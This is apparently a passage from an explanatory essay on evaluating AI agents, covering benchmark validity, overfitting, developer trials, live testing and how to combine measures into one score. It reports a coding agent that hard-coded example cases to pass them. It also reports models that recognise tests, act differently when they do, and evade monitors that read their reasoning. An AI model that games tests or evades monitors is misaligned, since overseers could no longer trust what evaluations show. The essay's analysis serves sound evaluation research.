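Construct validity can also fail when an agent has the ability being tested but doesn't pass. SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed each fault. OpenAI points out that programmers write such tests to check that specific change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. For instance, a test might require an error message with wording that the task doesn't specify.

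Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compare each task's description with its tests. The two models flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had found too strict and only 4% of those known to be fine. Across whole benchmarks, they flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. Correcting for those error rates lowers the SWE-bench Verified figure to 22%.

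The 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. When Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests, 61% of 2,186 patches that had previously failed on flagged tasks passed. On these tasks, the score partly measures whether an agent guesses the original programmer's choices. It may also reflect memorization, since the original fixes are public and a model may have seen them in training.

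Epoch AI, a research group, earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible, but that estimate now looks too low.

### Above 90 on the examples, 9.9 on the rest

An agent can pass a test because its developer fitted it to the test's examples, which is called overfitting. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 25 tasks in which a coding agent must build or improve another agent.

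In ten of the jobs, the coding agent starts with only a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit several versions and see how each one scores on the examples. The evaluators then freeze the finished agent and run it on six new cases.

Five models each attempted the ten jobs. Eleven of the 50 runs ended development scoring at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on the new cases. In one of these runs, the coding agent had written the two examples into the program.

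Overfitting doesn't explain the whole drop. The new cases are harder because they are designed to cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. Many of the delivered agents also didn't work at all. Across the ten jobs, 58% of the traced attempts at new cases failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

Five other jobs allow a cleaner comparison because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. In each, the coding agent had to raise an existing agent's score on a benchmark. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. On PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced an agent that sorted tasks by keyword and followed prepared instructions for each category it had seen. Its score rose 59.4 points on the visible tasks and fell 15.1 on the hidden ones.

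Some of this gap is luck, because the evaluators keep whichever version scored highest on the visible cases. The same would happen at the airline if its developers tried ten versions of agent A on the same 100 tasks. If every version had a true success rate of 80%, the best of the ten would score about 86% on average, but it would average only 80% on new tasks.

On two of the building jobs, agents built with two examples scored about 30 points higher on new cases than agents built with none, but agents built with four did no better than those built with two. This is weak evidence because each condition had only three runs. The usual protection is to keep some tasks hidden from developers, as Kapoor and colleagues urged in 2024.

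### Models that recognise a test

Hidden tasks don't help if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The latest evidence comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing that it was in a test. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

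A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose an agent never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of the tests. Then

measured violation rate = (1 − r) × violation rate in real use

Agent B commits grave violations in 0.5% of test runs. Suppose it commits none when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognised nine tests in ten, its rate with real customers would be 5%. If it recognised every test, the airline would measure a rate of zero however often the agent committed grave violations with real customers.

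A model can detect that it is being tested and still behave as it would in real use. Signs that it has detected a test are a reason to doubt a good result, but they don't prove it false. An evaluator can check whether detection changes the model's behaviour by running the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal the test.

Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but a comparison of two models is thin evidence for so broad a claim. Mowshowitz argues more convincingly that if tests become more misleading with each model, a new model that scores the same as an old one may be worse.

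One response is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with the company's own traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

### When customers ask for other things

Even a test with good construct validity can forecast badly if real requests come in different proportions from the test's tasks. If wᵢ is the share of real requests of kind i, and pᵢ is the agent's success rate on that kind, then

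success in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Agent A succeeds on 80% of every kind of request, so the proportions don't affect its success rate. Agent B always fails on certain kinds, which make up 20% of the test, and succeeds on all others. If those kinds make up 5% of real requests, B will succeed 95% of the time, and if they make up 40%, it will succeed only 60% of the time. A and B tied on the test, but either could be much better for this airline. The airline can estimate the proportions from its old chats before it buys either agent.

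### Code that passes the tests but that nobody would accept

Other gaps between test results and real use show up only when someone measures both, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's automated tests check whether a change to a program fixes a reported fault. In a real project, a maintainer also has to agree to merge the change into the official version.

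METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

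After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 points below the test score on average. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes had long-winded code or ignored the project's standards, and others broke something else or didn't properly fix the fault.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The gap is 35 points without the adjustment, which assumes that the maintainers' inconsistency lowers acceptance of human and AI code in the same proportion. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It found one exception in the 27 issues it checked, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that exceptions may be fairly common, which would make the gap smaller. However, a patch that passes relaxed tests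 may still not be good enough to merge.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after reviewers comment on it. Better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date.

Acceptance also seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This difference is much smaller and no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out. The study is good evidence that a score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues, but weak evidence about whether the gap is growing.

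### Developers with and without AI

El Filali and Bedar repeat a question from Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench: would a system that solves a benchmark make a person more productive? They consider SWE-bench a success by this standard because fixing bugs is everyday work.

In early 2025, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's issues on their own, according to METR. But in the first direct measurement of whether such results carry over to real use, a METR trial from February to June that year, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task a developer planned to do, then compared the times.

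METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

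The later figures suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

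A trial will show less benefit from AI if developers withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the average saving per task is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the average saving measured in the trial falls to about 17%.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. Time has also become harder to measure because developers now work on something else while an agent runs, and sometimes run several agents at once. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. It could also assign AI access by developer instead of by task. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

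SWE-bench scores may still be accurate, because they measure what a model does alone, while the trials measure what a person gains from using it. A developer can lose time explaining a task, waiting for the answer and checking it, even if the model succeeds fairly often. A company that wants to know how a model affects productivity has to measure productivity directly.

### Work that a script cannot check

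Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with checkable answers. Developers can also train models more easily on such tasks, so progress on benchmarks may overstate progress on other kinds of work. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended work to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly at tasks that software can check but remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

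Suppose an agent writes working code for every experiment in a research project but draws the wrong conclusion from the results. A script that checks only the code would pass the run even though the researchers using the agent would reject its conclusion.

### What an airline can learn from live use

If test scores are an uncertain guide, the airline could run a live comparison, which sends each customer to one of two agents at random. This tests the agents on real requests in their real proportions, and customers can't choose the agent that suits them.

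Its main weakness is the number of chats it needs. Telling an 80% success rate from 78% takes about 6,500 chats per agent, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The airline also still needs a grader to decide whether each chat succeeded.

**User feedback** can be a misleading substitute. The customer with the uninsured economy seat will probably be annoyed if the agent correctly refuses to cancel and pleased if it breaks the policy and cancels anyway. An airline that chose its agent by customer ratings could therefore end up with one that breaks the policy. El Filali and Bedar raise a similar concern about public arenas, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The votes measure perceived quality, and voters may prefer long or confident answers to accurate ones.

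Feedback can still reveal problems that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the models as a new standard for professional work. Ten days after the system card came out, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that users' reactions to Astra were mostly negative. Mowshowitz thinks Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make the models "nice to work with". People who post their reactions aren't a random sample of users, so their comments can't show how common the problem is.

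**Incident counts** record actual harm, but they also depend on how many chats an agent handles and how often people notice the harm, so a low count can mean that nobody is looking for it. In a million chats, A would commit 20,000 minor violations and B 5,000 grave ones. If customers reported one in a hundred of the wrong seat changes and half of the wrong cancellations, the airline would receive 200 complaints about A and 2,500 about B. Those totals would help show which agent upsets more people, but they would rank the agents in the opposite order from their violation rates.

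Sometimes there is no comparison group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and concluded that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

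This evidence is much closer to real use than a benchmark is, but outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

### The case for testing before release

Another drawback of live evidence is that collecting it exposes customers to the system's mistakes. Suppose the airline wants to know whether a new version of B has halved the rate of grave violations, from 0.5% to 0.25%. By the same standards as before, it would need about 9,400 chats with each version. Together, those chats would produce about 70 grave violations, such as cancelling strangers' bookings. The same number of runs in a test environment would cost about $7,500, without harming any customers.

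Benchmarks are also repeatable. The airline can change one instruction and rerun the same 100 tasks that afternoon, whereas what real customers want changes between June and December. Running every task five times costs $50 with A and $200 with B. El Filali and Bedar argue that even a small, imperfect set of tests is useful early in development, because changes then tend to have large effects. Teams without tests learn about failures from user reports and incidents, after the failures have caused harm.

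A benchmark can be useful even if its scores don't match the real success rate. If the scores are always about ten points too high, the airline can subtract ten, and if they rank agents correctly, the airline can use them to choose between agents. But the airline has to confirm that these patterns hold by comparing test scores with graded samples of real chats. It also has to repeat the comparison whenever the agent or the customers change, because a correction that worked for one agent may be wrong for the next.

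## Whether several measures can be combined into one score

After all its tests, the airline has a page of figures for each agent, covering success, consistency, cost and violations. It can buy only one agent, so somebody will suggest combining the figures into a total. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. Quality has several attributes, and a system can improve on one without improving on the others.
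2. Real systems rank differently on these attributes.
3. No exchange rate between the attributes suits every user.

If all three are true, a single score either hides differences that matter or imposes somebody's weights on everybody else.

The first premise is true within limits. A and B succeed equally often but differ in almost everything else. However, some attributes depend on each other. For example, an agent can't succeed in all four runs of a task more often than it succeeds in a single run. The other two premises depend on how real systems behave and what their users want.

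### Do current models rank alike?

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of messy and contradictory files. The models ran in five scaffolds at three effort settings, three times each, for a total of 84,600 runs. A run passes only if it meets every requirement for its task. On the 90 tasks that a model judge graded, 381 of the 721 requirements concern safety, such as not sharing private information.

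The table shows eight of the models, with averages over scaffolds and effort settings.

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed three times out of three | Cost per run | Runs failing a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | $1.10 | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | $0.83 | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | $0.19 | 9.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | $0.56 | 9.5% |
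| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | $0.46 | 20.6% |
| Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% | $0.085 | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | $0.32 | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | $0.014 | 20.6% |

A rank correlation shows how far two measures put the models in the same order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation of success with each of the other measures is:

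- 0.98 with passing three times out of three
- 0.81 with safety
- −0.78 with low cost

Consistency therefore adds almost nothing to the ranking of these models, which counts against the second premise. It matters only when two models score almost the same. For example, Hy4 passes slightly more runs than Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus passes all three runs on slightly more tasks.

Safety correlates with success partly by definition, because a run that fails a safety requirement can't count as a success. Measuring safety only on runs that met every other requirement lowers the correlation to 0.65. Among those runs, GPT-6.2 Astra failed a safety requirement in 4.2% and Gemini 4 Carbon in 13.8%, even though the two models succeeded in almost the same share of runs overall.

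These safety figures are rough. They don't distinguish minor failures from serious ones, and a run can fail by leaving something out. When people rechecked 17 of the safety failures the judge had flagged, they agreed with only 10.

Cost clearly supports the premise, since the more successful models mostly cost more. Eight of the 19 models are on the frontier for success and cost.

Even the ranking by success rate depends on how the effort settings are weighted. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks fourth when the three settings count equally, but it ranks first at the highest setting, with 66.4%.

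The same data illustrate the third premise in dollars. GPT-6 Astra passes 1.1 more runs per 100 than GPT-6.1 Sol and costs $0.91 more per run, so each extra pass costs about $83. A company might pay that for a correct invoice, but few people would pay it for a better dinner recommendation. The lead is also small and may be due to chance, in which case the extra money buys no additional passes.

But users don't have to agree on an exact rate. Anyone who cares only about success and cost, and would pay less than $83 for an extra pass, should choose Sol, whether they would pay $1 or $50. The third premise is a problem only when some users' rates are above $83 and others' are below it.

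### Votes that go round in a circle

The airline might try to avoid choosing weights by giving each measure one vote. Here are the agents' positions on three measures:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@4 | A | B | C |
| pass^4 | B | C | A |
| Cost | C | A | B |

A ranks above B on two of the three measures, B ranks above C on two, and C ranks above A on two. Whichever agent the airline picks, another ranks above it on most of the measures. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785.

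The airline could reasonably drop pass@4, because it can't retry a wrong cancellation. C then beats A on both remaining measures, but B and C each beat the other on one. The airline still has to decide how much B's extra consistency is worth.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a real cycle among three older models answering MMLU's questions on formal logic:

| | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
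|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Time in seconds | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Length of answer in bytes | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so ranking the models by who wins on most measures produces a cycle. Researchers searched through sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. This shows that cycles are possible in most subjects, but not how often a sensible choice of measures would produce one.

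Giving every measure one vote is also a choice of weights. It is a poor choice here because it counts length as much as accuracy, and hardly anybody cares whether an answer is one byte long or two.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every other way has some defect too. He was writing about voters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that the theorem also covers one person who ranks options by several criteria, as the airline does. With at least two measures and three agents, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

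- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- Weak Pareto principle: if every measure ranks A above B, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how the measures rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single measure always decides the result.

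Majority voting breaks the ordering condition. Averaging each agent's ranks avoids cycles but breaks independence. In the airline's vote, the ranks of A, B and C each add up to 6, so the three tie. Now suppose a vendor enters agent E, which costs $0.20 per run and is worse than all three on both other measures. E comes between A and B on cost, so B drops from third to fourth and its total rises to 7. A and C stay at 6, so adding an agent that nobody would buy puts B behind them.

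*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to multi-task benchmarks, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The theorem covers benchmarks that rank models by how often each one beats the others, such as HELM, a large suite of language-model tests. These benchmarks violate the theorem's independence condition.

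Zhang and Hardt tested how much this matters on 11 such benchmarks. They took the top fifth of the models on each benchmark and added weaker models to the comparison. On more than half of the benchmarks, they could move a top model at least half the length of the ranking. They chose the added models to disrupt the ranking as much as possible, so an ordinary new entry would usually change it much less.

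Real measures may never produce the combinations of rankings that cause the problem in the theorem. Gordienko and colleagues examine several conditions under which majority voting gives a proper ranking. One is single-peakedness, which means the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. For example, if the models are lined up by size, the smallest might rank highest on speed, the largest on accuracy, and one in between on a third measure.

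With three agents and no ties, this condition means that one of them never comes last. A, B and C each come last once, so they don't meet it. In tests on HELM's results for MMLU, 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures met the condition in every subject. Evaluators therefore can't assume that voting is safe, but they can check whether it is for their own data.

### What numbers add

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but the airline also knows the size of each difference. A costs $0.30 less than B, and B's pass^4 is 0.39 higher. These numbers contain more information than the ranks, but they don't determine whether saving $0.30 is worth more than gaining 0.39 in pass^4.

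According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the impossibility remains even with numbers if each has its own scale and nothing connects the scales. Any rule that escapes it has to compare the measures in some way:

- A sum compares gains, such as a dollar saved and a point of success.
- A rule that uses each agent's worst score compares levels, such as whether a consistency of 0.41 is worse than a cost score of 0.20.
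- A rule that counts how many measures fall below a pass mark needs only a pass mark for each.

Adding several measures into one score sets how much gain on one makes up for a loss on another. A plain average does this too, at a rate that depends on the units the evaluator happens to use. Zhang and Hardt note that one task can dominate an average if its scores vary more than the others', and that an average rewards progress on easy tasks more than on hard ones.

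They also measured how much such weights matter by calculating what would happen if part of a task's answer key were random. This shrinks the differences between models' scores on the task without changing their order, so it works like lowering the task's weight. On the OpenLLM leaderboard, which averages six tasks, they could move a model 45% of the way through the ranking without cutting any task's weight by more than half relative to the others.

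Benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models more differently were more sensitive to these changes. If tasks or measures rank the models in mostly the same order, the weights hardly matter, and the main statistical case for a single score rests on this.

### The evidence for one general factor

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method uses the results of models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, and gives a model a higher score for doing better on harder ones. This allows comparisons between models that were not tested on any of the same benchmarks.

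The index works because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks with enough models in common. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the factors behind these correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then repeats this for the variation that remains. The first component explained about half the variation and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. All but one of the other components were small enough to be noise.

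The exception was a borderline second component. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. The analysis dates from the release of Gemini 3 and covers models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so today's models may differ.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong positive correlations in a study of 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Together, these results are a serious objection to the second premise. If a model that is better at one thing is usually better at everything, averages with almost any weights will rank models in a similar order.

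The first of several reasons not to rely on this when choosing an agent is that the correlations come partly from comparing old models with new ones. Krakauer's models span 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. A buyer usually chooses among recent models of similar strength. The rank correlation between success and safety is 0.81 across all 19 ShellBench models but only 0.49 among the six most successful, though six models are too few for a precise figure.

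Even with a correlation of 0.73, two benchmarks will rank nearly a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders if their scores follow bell curves.

The number of factors also varies between studies. The *ADELE technical blog* lists one analysis that found three factors, another that found one, and Epoch's, which found two. It attributes the disagreement partly to changes in the models that researchers test.

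It isn't clear why the factor exists, either. Epoch AI's analysis gives two possible explanations. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working separately on every skill that customers want. If the second is right, the correlation will last only as long as developers keep paying for all those skills. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

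Most importantly for the airline, the benchmarks behind these indexes measure capability. They don't include cost or the harm that an agent does. Studies of safety find much less unity:

- *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explains 47% of the variation and fits poorly, while three explain 77%. On the factor for strictness of refusal, three benchmarks pull in one direction and a fourth, OR-Bench-Hard, pulls in the other.
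- *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines benchmarks of agent safety. Its first component explains 48.7% of the variation, but it puts safety on one benchmark, AgentHarm, in the opposite direction to capability. A version based on ranks found no factor that stood out from chance, so the audit does not claim that a general safety factor exists.
- *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmarks report more capable models being easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. It calls this evidence preliminary.

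A capability index is useful for tracking progress over years, as individual benchmarks become too easy, but it is harder to use in a trade-off. Epoch AI says an ECI value is abstract on its own and converts it back into expected benchmark scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ. The airline could learn from such an index that one model is more capable than another, but not how many dollars the difference is worth.

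### Money and time as common units

Another answer to the third premise is that people compare unlike things every day by putting a price on them. The earlier calculation of full cost per request did this for wages and model fees. With the cost of checking A's chats included, it gave $1.60 for A, $1.32 for B and $1.54 for C.

Those figures left out policy violations. Suppose each of A's minor violations costs $1, which adds two cents. B handles 80% of requests, and the airline sends the rest to staff. A grave violation in 0.5% of B's runs therefore affects 0.4% of all requests. If g is the cost of one grave violation in dollars, then

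B's full cost = 1.32 + 0.004 × g

Agent B is the cheapest if g is below about $54, and agent C is the cheapest if g is higher. If g is $500, a plausible price for a lost flight and a new ticket, B costs $3.32 per request.

Converting the measures to dollars gives the airline a single ranking and shows which price that ranking depends on. But the ranking also depends on whose losses are included, and somebody has to decide that before a dollar total can settle the comparison. If most affected passengers never complain, a cancelled booking may cost the airline only $20 on average, and B looks best. Counting what the passengers lose would favour C.

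Some benchmarks tie their tasks to paid work. In GDPval, as Koc and colleagues describe it, experts compare models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations without knowing which is which. Each comparison yields a preference, not a dollar amount. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects of known value, so an evaluator can add up what the completed projects were worth. That sum gives more weight to valuable projects, which makes sense for a buyer of labour, but it does not subtract the damage an agent might do while working on the projects it fails.

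METR scores models in time instead of money. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. This puts short and long tasks on one scale that most people understand. But the horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has at least a 50% chance of completing tasks of up to 68 steps, but at least a 90% chance only for tasks of up to 10.

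A task's length also isn't the only thing that makes it hard for a model, as METR's tests of open-ended work showed. A time horizon leaves out the price of a run and the consequences of a failed one, so the airline could not use it to choose between A and B.

### One decision needs one choice

Deciding from separate measures still requires the value judgment that critics of single scores worry about. The airline has to pick an agent, and a developer has to either release a model or hold it back. A manager who decides from a page of separate figures weighs them without writing the weights down, so two managers can reach different decisions from the same page without knowing why they disagree. Written weights can be wrong, but other people can see them and object.

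This is a good reason for the airline to work out its own score, but a much weaker reason for a public leaderboard to work out one score for airlines, law firms and students, whose decisions differ.

Some decisions also require less than a full ranking. When the airline buys an agent, it only needs to know which one is best. A release decision usually concerns one system and depends on whether that system is good enough, which its rank among competitors doesn't show.

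### Four ways of combining the measures

To calculate a total, the airline first has to put its measures on the same scale. Suppose it uses the success rate, pass^4 and the severity-weighted safety score as they are, and converts cost linearly so that a free run scores 1 and a run that costs $0.50 scores 0.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Consistency (pass^4) | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
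| Low cost | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Safety | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 |

**Weighted mean.** If xᵢ is the score on measure i and wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1, then

weighted mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Any of the three agents can win, depending on the weights:

| Weights for success, consistency, low cost and safety | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
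| 0.8, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

A mean lets a good score on one measure make up for a bad score on another. This is reasonable for cost and success, but less so for safety. B sometimes cancels strangers' bookings, but so rarely that this lowers its total by only 0.00125, even when safety has a quarter of the weight.

Mehta's CLEAR framework uses a weighted mean of its five measures. Each measure has a default weight of 0.2, but Mehta suggests that a financial company might give 0.4 to reliability and 0.3 to assurance. Letting users set the weights answers the third premise fairly well, but the framework's scaling causes a new problem because an agent's cost score depends on which other agents are in the comparison. The cheapest agent gets a cost score of 1 and the most expensive gets 0.

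Suppose the airline scales cost this way and gives equal weights to success, pass^4 and cost. C then beats B by 0.80 to 0.53. Adding a useless agent that costs $2 per run raises B's cost score from 0 to 0.82, and B then beats C by 0.807 to 0.800. As with ranks, an irrelevant alternative has changed the winner. The airline can prevent this by fixing the ends of the cost scale in advance.

**Geometric mean.** With equal weights,

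geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

This gives 0.71 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.81 for C. It gives agents with uneven scores a lower total than the ordinary mean does, and a zero on any measure makes the total zero. That is useful if every measure is essential, but a run that cost $0.50 would also get a total of zero, however good the agent was otherwise.

A geometric mean that divides by cost doesn't require a top price, and it ranks the systems in the same order whether the airline pays in dollars or euros. But its weights fix what percentage change in success rate offsets a given percentage change in cost. With equal weights, halving the cost counts as much as doubling the success rate, which few airlines would accept.

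The worst-score method judges each agent by its weakest measure, so A gets 0.41 for consistency, B gets 0.20 for cost and C gets 0.70. This prevents high scores from hiding a weakness, but improving any other measure doesn't raise the agent's combined score.

ShellBench's rule that a run must meet every requirement works the same way within a task. In one task, the agent had to pick a restaurant and name the files that determined the choice. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, but only 220 runs passed, and 518 failed only because they didn't name the right files. Under this rule, a run fails for that omission just as it would for leaking private data.

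With equal weights, C wins under all three methods, which might seem to settle the matter. But that agreement depends on the $0.50 limit. If the airline decides instead that only a run costing $2 deserves a zero, B's cost score rises to 0.80 and B wins under all three:

| Method | Zero at $0.50 per run | Zero at $2 per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | A 0.75, B 0.70, C 0.83 | A 0.79, B 0.85, C 0.84 |
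| Geometric mean, equal weights | A 0.71, B 0.60, C 0.81 | A 0.75, B 0.84, C 0.83 |
| Worst score | A 0.41, B 0.20, C 0.70 | A 0.41, B 0.80, C 0.70 |

Both columns use the same weights. The way an evaluator scales a measure can matter as much as its weight, and readers are less likely to notice the scaling.

The airline can also set limits first and rank only the agents that meet them. Suppose it requires a success rate of at least 65%, excludes any agent known to commit grave violations, and ranks the rest by full cost per request. B drops out, and C ranks first at $1.54, ahead of A at $1.62, counting A's minor violations at $1 each. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as this kind of hard limit.

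This method suits the airline best of the four, because a low price can't compensate for an agent that cancels strangers' bookings. It still depends on value judgments about where to set the limits. If the airline raises the minimum success rate to 75%, C drops out and A wins. If it also requires a pass^4 of at least 0.6, A drops out too and no agent is left. The airline can then conclude that it should keep its staff on the chats for now, whereas an average would always rank some agent first.

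Limits also make small measurement errors matter more. Agent A's true success rate is 80%, but in a single pass through the 100 tasks it has about a 9% chance of scoring below 75 and being rejected. The airline should therefore repeat the test for agents that score close to a limit.

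## Evaluation frameworks for developers, buyers and regulators

Limits like these are only as reliable as the measurements they are based on, and the right way to measure depends on who will use the results. A developer needs to know what to fix, a buyer which system to choose, and a regulator whether a company tested its system properly before selling it.

### Three purposes that people confuse

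El Filali and Bedar blame much of the confusion about benchmarks on people mixing up three purposes:

- Checking that a change broke nothing. This serves developers, who care about movement more than about the score itself. If a model drops 20 points on MMLU after a change to its training data, something has gone wrong, whatever score it started from.
- Ranking systems. This serves buyers, and it works only while the tasks are still hard and the models haven't seen the answers.
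- Measuring a scientific capability, such as reasoning. This serves researchers. El Filali and Bedar consider it the most fragile of the three, because nobody has an accepted way to define such abilities even in people.

Whether a task is useful depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If A, B and C all pass a task every time, the task can't help the airline choose between them, but each developer can use it to notice when an update breaks something.

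El Filali and Bedar also want organisations to connect each test to a decision. A risk assessment lists the harms the airline won't accept, such as cancelling a stranger's booking, and an evaluation measures how often they happen. The airline then uses the result to decide whether to release the agent, undo a change or send more chats to its staff.

### From hard target to regression check

Anthropic, like El Filali and Bedar, describes tests that begin as hard targets and become regression checks as agents improve. El Filali and Bedar put the starting success rate below 10%. Once the agent passes nearly every time, developers keep the test and run it after every change to check that the agent can still do what it used to do.

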